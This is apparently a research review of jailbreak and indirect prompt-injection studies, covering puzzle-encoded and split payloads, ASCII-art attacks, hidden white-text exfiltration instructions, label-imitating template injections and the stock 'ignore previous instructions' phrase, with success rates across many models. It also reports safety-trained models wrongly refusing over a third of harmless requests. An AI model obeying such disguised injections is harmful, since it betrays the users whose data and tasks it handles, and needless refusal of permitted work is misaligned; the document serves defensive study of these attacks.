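The last column shows that with the telling word visible, the attack succeeded 88.3% of the time on Mistral Nemo and 74.8% on Phi 3.5 Mini, although both models had always refused the plain request. Hiding the word therefore can't explain these successes. The most likely cause is the task frame, but the prompts were also longer than the plain request and structured differently, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

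With GPT-4o, however, stating the word cut the success rate by more than half, which suggests that much of the attack's success depended on disguising the word. When the researchers attributed the answer to a fictional criminal, GPT-4o's rate with the word stated was zero for all ten encodings. Berezin and colleagues think that developers had already trained the model to resist well-known role-play tricks.

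No single explanation fits all six models. With the weaker models, a hard puzzle mainly hinders the attacker, because these models comply as soon as they understand the task. With GPT-4o, hiding the word does seem to help the attacker.

The paper's highest success rates are less informative because each is the best result from 60 combinations of encoding, level of help and framing. They reflect what an attacker might find after a long search. The best combination for each model and request reached at least 96% on four of the models, between 67% and 94% on GPT-4o, and between 55% and 97% on Llama 3.2 3B. The JailbreakBench figures also allow for repeated tries, and successful Python puzzles took an average of 3.7 queries on GPT-4o.

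### Why did ASCII-art prompts work?

ASCII art is pictures or large letters made of ordinary keyboard characters. In *ArtPrompt* (2024), Jiang and colleagues replaced the harmful word in a request with an ASCII drawing of it and added instructions for reading the drawing. According to Berezin and colleagues, Jiang's team attributed the attack's success to language models' inability to interpret text spatially.

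Berezin and colleagues had found in earlier work that models generally can't read ASCII art as intended. They point out that this contradicts the attack's success, because a model that can't read the drawing doesn't know what the request is about and shouldn't be able to give the harmful answer. They conclude that the drawing is incidental and that any task whose solution is the missing word could replace it.

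Their results support half of this. Base64, phonetic spelling and Python code all did better than ASCII art on JailbreakBench, where ArtPrompt succeeded on only 27% to 30% of requests, so a drawing isn't necessary. But that doesn't explain how a model answers when it can't read the drawing. It may decode the word from the step-by-step directions, or it may guess the word from the rest of the sentence, in which case the attack doesn't need the encoded word. Replacing the encoded word with a random string and checking whether the attack still works could separate these possibilities. Berezin and colleagues propose this test but leave it for future research.

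Later tests complicate the claim that models can't read these drawings. Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 2 9B understood the ASCII-art words, refused and explained why. The models may also have guessed the words from context. All ten ASCII-art prompts produced harmful responses from GPT-4.1.

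Ahn and Lee found a success rate of 1.2% for ArtPrompt on the same model, using requests from the same collection. Chance variation in a sample of ten can't explain a gap that large, so the prompts, the model's settings or the definitions of success must have differed. This is a good reason to distrust any single success rate for this attack.

### What if nobody has asked the model to solve a puzzle?

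All these tests use jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model to solve the puzzle. In an indirect injection, the puzzle might be in a document that the user wants summarised, and the model may never try to solve it.

The second of the four steps, assembly, therefore has two parts when the payload is a puzzle:

P(assemble | pass) = P(start | pass) × P(solve | pass, start)

In a jailbreak test, the model almost always attempts the puzzle. It may attempt far fewer of the puzzles it finds in documents. In a made-up example, a model that attempts 5% of those puzzles and solves 90% of the ones it attempts would recover the instruction 4.5% of the time. For the attack to succeed, the model must then also obey the instruction.

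Jailbreaks and injections also differ in their reasons for using a puzzle. A jailbreak uses one to hide words that the model has learned to refuse, but in an injection, neither "blue teapot" nor a request to forward an email is forbidden. The model should be wary of an injection because the instructions come from a document. A puzzle doesn't hide this, because the document must still include a visible request to solve it.

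Nguyen and colleagues describe their tests as prompt injections, but they sent the prompts to the models directly, so these were jailbreaks in the sense used here. They converted ten AdvBench requests into four forms and tried the resulting 40 prompts on 14 models between April and June 2025. Average success was 52% for payload splitting, 46% for base64, 45% for ASCII art and 38% for strings of optimised gibberish added to the request. They also counted unclear and unrelated responses as successes, so a Llama model that couldn't decode base64 and wrote about something else raised the success rate. These percentages measure how often models failed to refuse, which is a poor guide to how often they carried out the hidden request.

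An experiment with real indirect injections suggests the opposite. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a web-search tool and access to a company database that contained a secret. The user asked for a summary of a blog post that contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the secret to the attacker's server. The researchers wrote 89 versions of the instruction and tested each on 28 models, once in its original form and once in each of 11 altered forms.

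Plain instructions succeeded most often, just over 12% of the time. Instructions with some terminal control codes added in front, which left them readable, succeeded almost as often. Success rates fell as the changes became more drastic, and instructions rewritten in emoji or binary rarely succeeded. The agents had no filter or other added defence, so the result fits the earlier invented example, in which plain text succeeded more often than split text when there was no filter.

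Rall and colleagues say that models now reliably detect base64, which used to work well in attacks. Their measurements can't confirm this because they recorded only whether the secret reached the server. A model that detected the attack would produce the same result as one that didn't decode the text. They also didn't test any word puzzles. An anagram next to a readable request to solve it may be easier to notice than a block of binary digits, and could succeed more or less often.

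*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether a model starts decoding without being asked. Graves hid short instructions inside trivia questions using Unicode characters that people can't see. Each told the model to reply with a word that, much like a marker phrase, differed from the correct answer. He tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and varied how much the system prompt revealed about the hidden text.

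Without hints or a code-execution tool, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the system prompt gave the decoding rules and the model had the tool, the rate reached 98% to 100% in the most vulnerable combinations of model and encoding. The models could recover the text but seldom did so without hints.

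The hints were in the system prompt, which models learn to trust, whereas an attacker who controls only a web page has to put the directions on that page. Graves didn't test that case, and he used invisible characters rather than a visible puzzle such as an anagram. His high rates show what models can decode with hints from a trusted source, while his low rates may understate the risk from a visible puzzle that comes with its own directions.

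Averaged over all the encoded trials, the tool also raised the rate from 0.8% to 49.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.1% to 20.6% on GPT-5.2. Code can decode characters exactly, and it could also check an anagram against a word list. A puzzle that is too hard for a model alone may therefore be easy for an agent that can run programs.

The wording of the hidden instruction affected the success rate even after the model had decoded it. The blunt version included an order to ignore previous instructions, while the simple version contained only a request for a word. The blunt version always came with full decoding rules, whereas the average for the simple version included trials with few hints or none. The blunt version still succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4 (23.9% against 32.0%) and GPT-5.2 (6.1% against 11.8%), probably because these models recognised a familiar attack once they had decoded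 it. It succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet 4 (59.6% against 43.7%), but the extra hints could explain that.

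## Why does the same attack work on one model and fail on another?

A more capable model is better at joining fragments and solving puzzles, but it may also be better at recognising that the result is harmful or came from a stranger. Greater capability can therefore make a disguised injection more or less successful, depending on which effect is stronger.

### How can success peak as models improve?

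In the four-step formula, a more capable model is more likely to assemble the payload and may be less likely to then obey it. With no filter and nothing to block the action, the attack's success rate is the product of these two probabilities, so it rises if the probability of assembly grows by a larger factor than the probability of obeying shrinks. If the old model assembled 40% of payloads and the new one assembles 80%, the success rate rises only if the new model obeys more than half as often as the old one. Once a model assembles 95% of payloads, assembly can barely improve, so even a slight drop in how often the model obeys lowers the success rate.

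The numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows what would happen if models became better at assembly but no warier.

| Model | Assembles | Obeys | Split instruction succeeds | Plain instruction succeeds | Split, with obedience fixed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 16% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 42% | 60% | 56% |
| Strong | 95% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
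| Very strong | 99% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 79% |

The split instruction works best on the medium model, while the plain one becomes less effective as the models improve. A tester who tried the split instruction on only two of the models could therefore conclude that better models are easier to attack or harder to attack, depending on which two were compared.

The peak also depends on the disguise. Almost any model can join "blue tea" and "pot", so that attack should behave much like plain text. A difficult crossword may work best on the strongest models. In line with this, Ahn and Lee found that hiding more words made the attack more effective against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less effective against a small Llama model.

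Better assembly comes with general capability, but wariness depends more on what the developer trained the model to do.

### Do models refuse a request they have reconstructed?

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared how 15 models responded to harmful requests when they were stated outright and when the models had to infer them. They wrote each of 100 AdvBench requests in four forms: stated outright, split into two complementary fragments, split into a chain of three, and split into four fragments connected by an idea the model had to supply.

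The researchers gave the models these texts alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of old books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which asked for the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 (full compliance) counted as harmful. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses.

| Form of the request | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
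|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Two fragments | 40 | 54 | 55 |
| Chain of three | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Four with a missing link | 48 | 60 | 60 |

Models refuse a request less often when they have to reconstruct it than when it is stated directly. The gap in refusals may be even larger than these figures show, because incomplete and confused answers counted as safe.

To check whether the models could reconstruct the requests, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful ones with harmless ones on similar subjects. GPT-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, reconstructed 95% to 100% of the fragmented harmless requests. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, it reconstructed all of the harmless requests and complied with 60% of the harmful ones. Since this model could already reconstruct nearly every request, the variation between models at least this capable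 is probably mostly due to differences in how readily they refuse harmful requests.

The next table shows nine of the 15 models at 64,000 tokens. The last column averages the three fragmented forms.

| Model | Harmful responses, stated request (%) | Harmful responses, reconstructed request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 29 |
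| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 85 |

The table shows that more capable models are sometimes more vulnerable to fragmented requests. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than the weaker GPT-4o mini, though the later GPT-5 models were much safer than both. The larger of the two Claude models did worse than the smaller one, and Gemini 3 Flash did worse than its predecessor. These models differ in training as well as capability, so we can't separate the two effects using this table.

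This experiment tested jailbreaks, because the user's own question asked the model to combine the pieces, whereas Lee and colleagues tested injections. That may explain why GPT-5.1 gave harmful responses to 28% of Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests when they had no surrounding text, but never acted on Lee and colleagues' fragments.

### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. Raising this setting gives a model more opportunity both to assemble a payload and to reason about it, without changing its training.

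More reasoning made GPT-oss-120b, a larger model in the same series, more resistant to the attack. At 64,000 tokens, with book text included, the rate of harmful responses to fragmented requests was 88% at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 37% at high. Without book text, the rates were 28%, 9% and 8%.

Fu and colleagues also examined what GPT-oss-20b wrote while reasoning about 900 fragmented requests. With low reasoning effort, it combined the pieces but failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases. High effort reduced that to 13.0%, though in another 10.0% the model gave a warning and complied anyway. Because the model could already combine the pieces in most cases with low effort, more reasoning could do little to help the attacker by improving assembly. The result might be different for a puzzle that the model could solve only after long reasoning.

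Tests of real injections suggest a smaller benefit from reasoning. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran a collection of successful attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

Safety training can change whether an attack works without making a model more capable. Fu and colleagues compared the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained for safer reasoning. The rate of harmful responses to fragmented requests fell from 66% to 18% with SafePATH and to 45% with STAR-1. However, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. A model can therefore resist disguised attacks by refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

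The untrained version also gave fewer harmful responses when the request was harder to reconstruct. The rate was about 53% with four fragments and a missing link, compared with 71% with two fragments. The model may have failed to find the link, and the scoring would have counted that failure as a safe response.

### Are newer models more resistant?

In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested four inexpensive models in an application that inserts outside text into a prompt template. The attacker controlled only the inserted text. In most versions of the attack, this text imitated the labels that separate a system prompt from a user's message, so that the injected instruction seemed to come from someone with more authority. The attacker aimed either to make the model abandon its task and output a random marker or to make it reveal a secret that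 the developer had told it to protect.

The study covered 16 scenarios and seven attack formats, and Rashidi ran every combination three times. The total was 5,760 trials, including tests that altered some of the attacker's characters and tests without an attack. The table shows success rates in per cent when the application inserted the text unchanged. The "bare request" column gives the marker results for the one format that imitated no labels.

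| Model | Marker, all formats | Marker, bare request | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97 | 96 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 88 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 100 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release date didn't predict resistance among the OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 mini is newer than GPT-4o mini but followed the injection more often, and did about as badly as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Release date may still matter, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the four models, resisted every injection. But Haiku is also the only one from another company, so the study can't separate the effect of its developer from that of its release date.

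The choice of model mattered far more than the template setting Rashidi set out to study. That setting rewrites certain characters, which breaks some of the imitated labels. It lowered marker success from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini, but by only six percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two on GPT-4.1 mini.

None of these attacks was split or written as a puzzle, so the models had nothing to assemble, and the differences came from whether they obeyed. The models' ranking could change with a disguised payload, particularly if one of the more obedient models were bad at solving it.

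In a larger comparison, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. They ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

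The researchers compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation (−0.31) wasn't statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% on Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Fu and colleagues had found Haiku more resistant than Sonnet to fragmented requests in long texts. A model's resistance to ordinary injections may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a split jailbreak.

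### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

An attacker who can't practise on the target model may develop an attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments in which agents handle office files, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each environment, the study paired five user tasks with each of four attack objectives, for 80 pairs in total.

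They used two automated methods, TAP and GCG. In TAP, which Lee and colleagues also used for comparison, a language model rewrites the injection after seeing how the agent responded. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to choose strings of tokens, mostly gibberish, that go before and after a plainly worded instruction. Neither method was designed to produce split instructions or puzzles.

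The best version of TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and 4.7% on GPT-5. Over four separate searches, however, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs with GPT-5. When a smaller and weaker attacker, GPT-5 mini, wrote the injections, the same method succeeded in only 10.7% of runs on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5.

A third model, Gemma3-4B, resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at its ordinary tasks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that its inability to follow complicated directions for using tools may have partly protected it. A model's capability can therefore help an attacker even when the instruction is in plain text, because the attack fails if the agent doesn't carry out the action correctly.

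The researchers took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strings designed for reuse across tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shared training or architecture seems to matter more for these attacks than similar size.

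Attacks written by people transferred better, but mainly from resistant models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful competition entries on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. An ordinary injection that works on a resistant model is therefore a concern for weaker ones too, but success on a weak model is little evidence that it will work on a stronger one.

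Puzzles might not follow this pattern. An anagram that gets past a strong model's defences could fail on a weaker model that can't solve it, even though the weaker model would have followed the unscrambled instruction.

### Why did GPT-5 ask questions instead of acting?

Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the agent asked for more details before acting, often even when the injection told it not to ask. Hofer and colleagues call this "defensive helpfulness" because the model appeared to be trying to do the task properly and didn't necessarily recognise an attack.

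The benchmark had no user to answer these questions. In a real application, a question gives the user a chance to notice something is wrong, but a user who replies "yes" could complete the attack. In one test, GPT-5 flagged the account number in a fake bill as unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's payment details in its plan.

Commands to abandon the user's task mostly failed on GPT-5. The successful injections looked like ordinary parts of the task, such as payment instructions in a bill the user had asked the agent to handle. This suggests a problem for split payloads, because the cue to reassemble them may look out of place in a bill. A cue that resembled a normal cross-reference might avoid the problem, but Hofer and colleagues didn't test one.

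### What do developers report about their newest models?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of agent safety. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one benchmark's results, which give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

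| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

These figures are comparable because they come from the same benchmark, with the same number of attempts allowed. But TechFeed reports that Anthropic helped create the benchmark, with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older test on which Claude models already had nearly perfect scores.

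OpenAI's figures come from different tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score implies a failure rate of 2.9%, but that isn't comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5. In *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, OpenAI said that its latest models already scored close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, so it had trained an automated attacker to find more weaknesses. A nearly perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. That same month, Anthropic's card reported a 20% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

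Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a more independent comparison and includes models from as late as November 2026. The company runs the same tests on models from different developers and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close to Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that anyone can download were generally more vulnerable.

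### How quickly does success grow with repeated attempts?

Success rates rise with the number of attempts, but more slowly than they would if each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

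The likely reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of the cases were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and the rest were immune. The overall success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the rates reported. Other combinations of vulnerability could fit these three numbers equally well, but the example shows why a rate for one attempt can't be converted into a rate for 100 without knowing how vulnerability varies between cases.

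The task also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have been stronger or the environment less restricted than in the Opus 4.6 test, so the higher rate doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 was less secure when coding.

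By July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On the new benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 comes from a different benchmark, so the more than twentyfold difference between it and the Opus 5 rate is a less fair measure of improvement.

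None of these figures measures split instructions or word puzzles separately. Anthropic's card divides its results among coding, computer use and browser use, and an adaptive attacker could have tried either disguise in any of them. A low overall rate could therefore include a high rate for one kind of attack. In Lee and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen-3.6-27B resisted most complete instructions but followed most split ones.

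## How do input and output formats change the success rate?

The same model can ignore an injection in one application and follow it in another, because applications differ in how they present outside text and in what they let the model return. The input format is the form in which untrusted text reaches the model, such as plain text, HTML or JSON (a notation that stores data in named fields). It affects whether the model assembles the payload and follows it. The output format is what the application requires the model to return, such as free text, a fixed label, a tool call or a set of fields that follows a template (a schema). It limits what the attacker can achieve if the model follows the payload.

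### Is structured input safer than plain text?

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 long tasks in simulated environments. One comparison changed only the format of the tool outputs, which were free-form text, JSON or YAML (the last two use named fields). Injections succeeded substantially more often in free-form text.

The researchers hypothesize that free-form text gives the model no clear boundary between data and instructions, while JSON syntax partly isolates a field's contents. This partly conflicts with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage's role by its style, since an injection keeps the same wording inside a JSON field. But the brackets and quotation marks may make even a fluent request look less like something a person typed.

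When the attacker could write to several fields of a tool's response, injections in the last field worked best. Reordering the fields could therefore change the success rate even if the injection stayed the same.

The wording of the injection also made a large difference. On GPT-5, success ranged from 1.2% with an older, well-studied attack to 59.1% with one that Mou and colleagues call "tool selection". None of their six attacks used splitting or a puzzle, so the advantage of JSON might not extend to attacks that do.

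### How often do injections on real web pages work?

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web for injections and tested some of them on models. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Data from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

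Most of these injections are crude. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and 99% order the model to do a different task. About 87% are invisible to human visitors. More than half are meant to make automated systems produce garbage, while many others are meant to protect a site's data or expose bots. Only 13 are meant to steal information. The search can't show how common split or puzzle injections are, because it could find only familiar phrases in readable form.

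The researchers took 100 injections and prepared each page in four forms. Thirteen models summarised every version, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each response by hand. The last column of the table gives the success rate excluding failed runs.

| Form of the page | Injection succeeded | Run failed | Success without failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
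| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low success rates for HTML and raw responses don't necessarily mean the models resisted the attacks. These inputs were often too long for a model's context window, so the model produced no usable output. Small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 8.0% on plain text. Leaving out the failed runs therefore removes many of the models most likely to follow injected instructions.

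If the failed runs had instead succeeded at that 8.0% rate, the total would rise to 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text. The failed runs therefore probably explain only part of the difference.

The researchers' main explanation is that markup shows the model which text is hidden, and that plain text loses those clues. If so, HTML would offer little protection against an injection in the visible part of a page, such as a forum comment.

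The plain-text rate may also be too low. About half of the collected injections were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends along with a page. Of the four forms, only the raw response includes these headers. If any of the 100 samples had its injection in a header, the plain-text version left that injection out, and the success rate for injections that did reach the model would be higher than 3.9%.

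### How can text extraction join or separate fragments?

Converting a web page to plain text can join the fragments of a split attack before the model receives them. Suppose a page has "blue tea" in one element and "pot" in the next. If the program that removes the markup puts nothing between them, the model receives "blue teapot" and needs no reconstruction cue. If the program starts a new line for each element, the fragments stay apart. A filter that checks the page before extraction would therefore examine different text from one that checks it afterwards.

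Extraction can also lose or scramble fragments. A program that reads straight across a two-column PDF mixes the columns, and a search system that cuts documents into short passages may retrieve one fragment without the other.

Invisible text often survives when software converts a PDF for a model. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, added injections in white, one-point type to scientific papers, and the conversion software extracted them along with the rest of the text.

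These experiments used complete instructions, and a format that weakens those could still help a split payload. HTML puts more text between two fragments than plain text does, and Lee and colleagues found that fragments worked only with filler around them.

### What can an injection change in a structured document?

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested models that turn industrial paperwork into structured records, such as safety classifications, work orders and customs forms. They put injections either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% in the document and 73.2% at the end of the prompt.

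The injections had five aims. The table shows success rates in per cent for the two commercial models. The figure for GPT-4o's omissions is calculated from its overall average.

| Aim of the injection | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Override the task, for instance to insert a marker phrase | 30 | 0 |
| Leak data | 40 | 2 |
| Break the schema | 46 | 1 |
| Omit information | 63 | 5 |
| Falsify a value | 100 | 45 |

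Three small open models averaged between 84% and 90%. The paper calls the Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one place and "Claude Sonnet 5" in others, so it is unclear which version produced the Claude results.

Falsification was the most successful aim in all six tasks. Overrides, the closest equivalent to a marker-phrase test, had the lowest overall success rate, at 47.7%. A tester who used only overrides would have given Claude a perfect score, even though Claude accepted false values in nearly half the trials.

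Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like an ordinary correction. It also fits the schema. They gave each model the schema along with the prompt, but injections that aimed to break the schema still succeeded 61% to 71% of the time, depending on the task. Software that enforced the schema would stop most of those injections, but it would accept a false price in the price field. Valid records can contain wrong values even without an attack. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

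The scoring may exaggerate some of the success rates, because a program searched each output for telltale text. A search for a false price would also match a warning that quoted the price in order to reject it. In one run, though, Claude's warning about an attempted leak repeated the confidential reference number, which was a real leak.

The study can't show whether structured output makes injections more or less successful, because it had no free-text version for comparison. It lists payload splitting among known techniques but didn't test it.

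### Can an attack succeed with only three possible answers?

Suppose an application screens grant proposals and can return only "approve", "reject" or "review". A tester submits a proposal containing a hidden instruction to write "blue teapot". The application discards any answer that isn't one of the three labels, so the measured success rate is 0%, even if the model assembles the payload every time and obeys it 30% of the time. In the four-step formula, the probability that the instruction takes effect is zero.

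An injection that asks for "approve" doesn't have this problem. The following invented results are for 100 proposals that deserve rejection.

| Answer | Without the injection | With the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 94 | 78 |
| Review | 4 | 8 |
| Approve | 2 | 14 |

The application approves 14 of the proposals with the injection, but it would have approved two of them anyway, so the injection adds 12 percentage points. If the applicant also benefits from "review", the increase is 16 points. The injection would have had little visible effect on proposals that deserved approval. A useful test therefore needs cases where the correct answer differs from the one the attacker wants, run both with and without the injection.

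*Semantics as a Shield* (2025) describes a harmless test in which a positive review ends with an instruction to classify it as negative. Label names can affect the result. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with other words, at least one new pair improved accuracy in seven of nine configurations. Average accuracy for pairs similar in meaning to the originals, such as "good" and "bad", improved in only three. An attacker who knew the new names could use them in the injection.

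Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested how often injections change a model's choice between permitted actions. They used TypeSafe AI's Jev, which assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. Across 510 cases, Jev's options were typically to finish the user's task, use the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted.

The injections raised the average probability of the attacker's choice by 4.3 percentage points, but Jev selected it in only nine cases (1.8%). Adding an order to ignore previous instructions reduced that number to zero. The researchers then let an automated search revise each injection up to 24 times, using the probabilities Jev reported. This raised the success rate to 3.5%, where success meant Jev made the attacker's choice in at least three of five new runs.

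Although the average was low, success rates differed widely between cases. When Jev initially favoured the safe action by a wide margin and the injection was only part of a longer text, only one of 468 attacks succeeded. This implies about 17 successes (40%) in the other 42 cases, where the initial decision was close or the attacker controlled most of the text. Wu and Lim found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test, but it suggests that borderline proposals would be the easiest to turn from "reject" into "approve".

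*FlipJev* (2026) reports that common injections asking for the wrong label never changed Jev's answer. But that experiment attacked only correct, confident decisions, not borderline ones. The paper also reports that an automated search found added text that could change decisions on many different inputs.

Jev differs from the models that most applications use. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) covers a wider range of systems that choose from fixed categories, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and Moonshot's Kimi-K3. As its title indicates, an application can't rely on low confidence to reveal a hijacked answer.

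### Does a strict format leave room to assemble the payload?

A model that can return only a label can't use its answer to join fragments or try different arrangements of letters. Unless it can reason before answering, it must do that work internally. Berezin and colleagues found that models can decode some words without writing them down, so a label-only format wouldn't stop every disguised instruction. It should hinder solving a difficult anagram more than joining "blue tea" and "pot".

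Research on ordinary tasks suggests how large the effect of format could be. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on difficult maths problems fell by nine percentage points when it had to use simple JSON, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. When it had to answer through a function call, which in practice left no visible reasoning, its accuracy fell by 50 points to 10%.

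*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes asking a model for JSON from enforcing it with software. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcement consistently improved results when the prompt asked for the same format. It also found that reasoning inside JSON can give worse results than reasoning freely.

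Losing the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the brackets and quotation marks, although the Llama result shows that enforcing the format can also do harm. Many strict formats leave room for reasoning. Some models reason before they produce the final answer, and a schema may ask for an explanation before the label. The model could write out the hidden instruction in that explanation.

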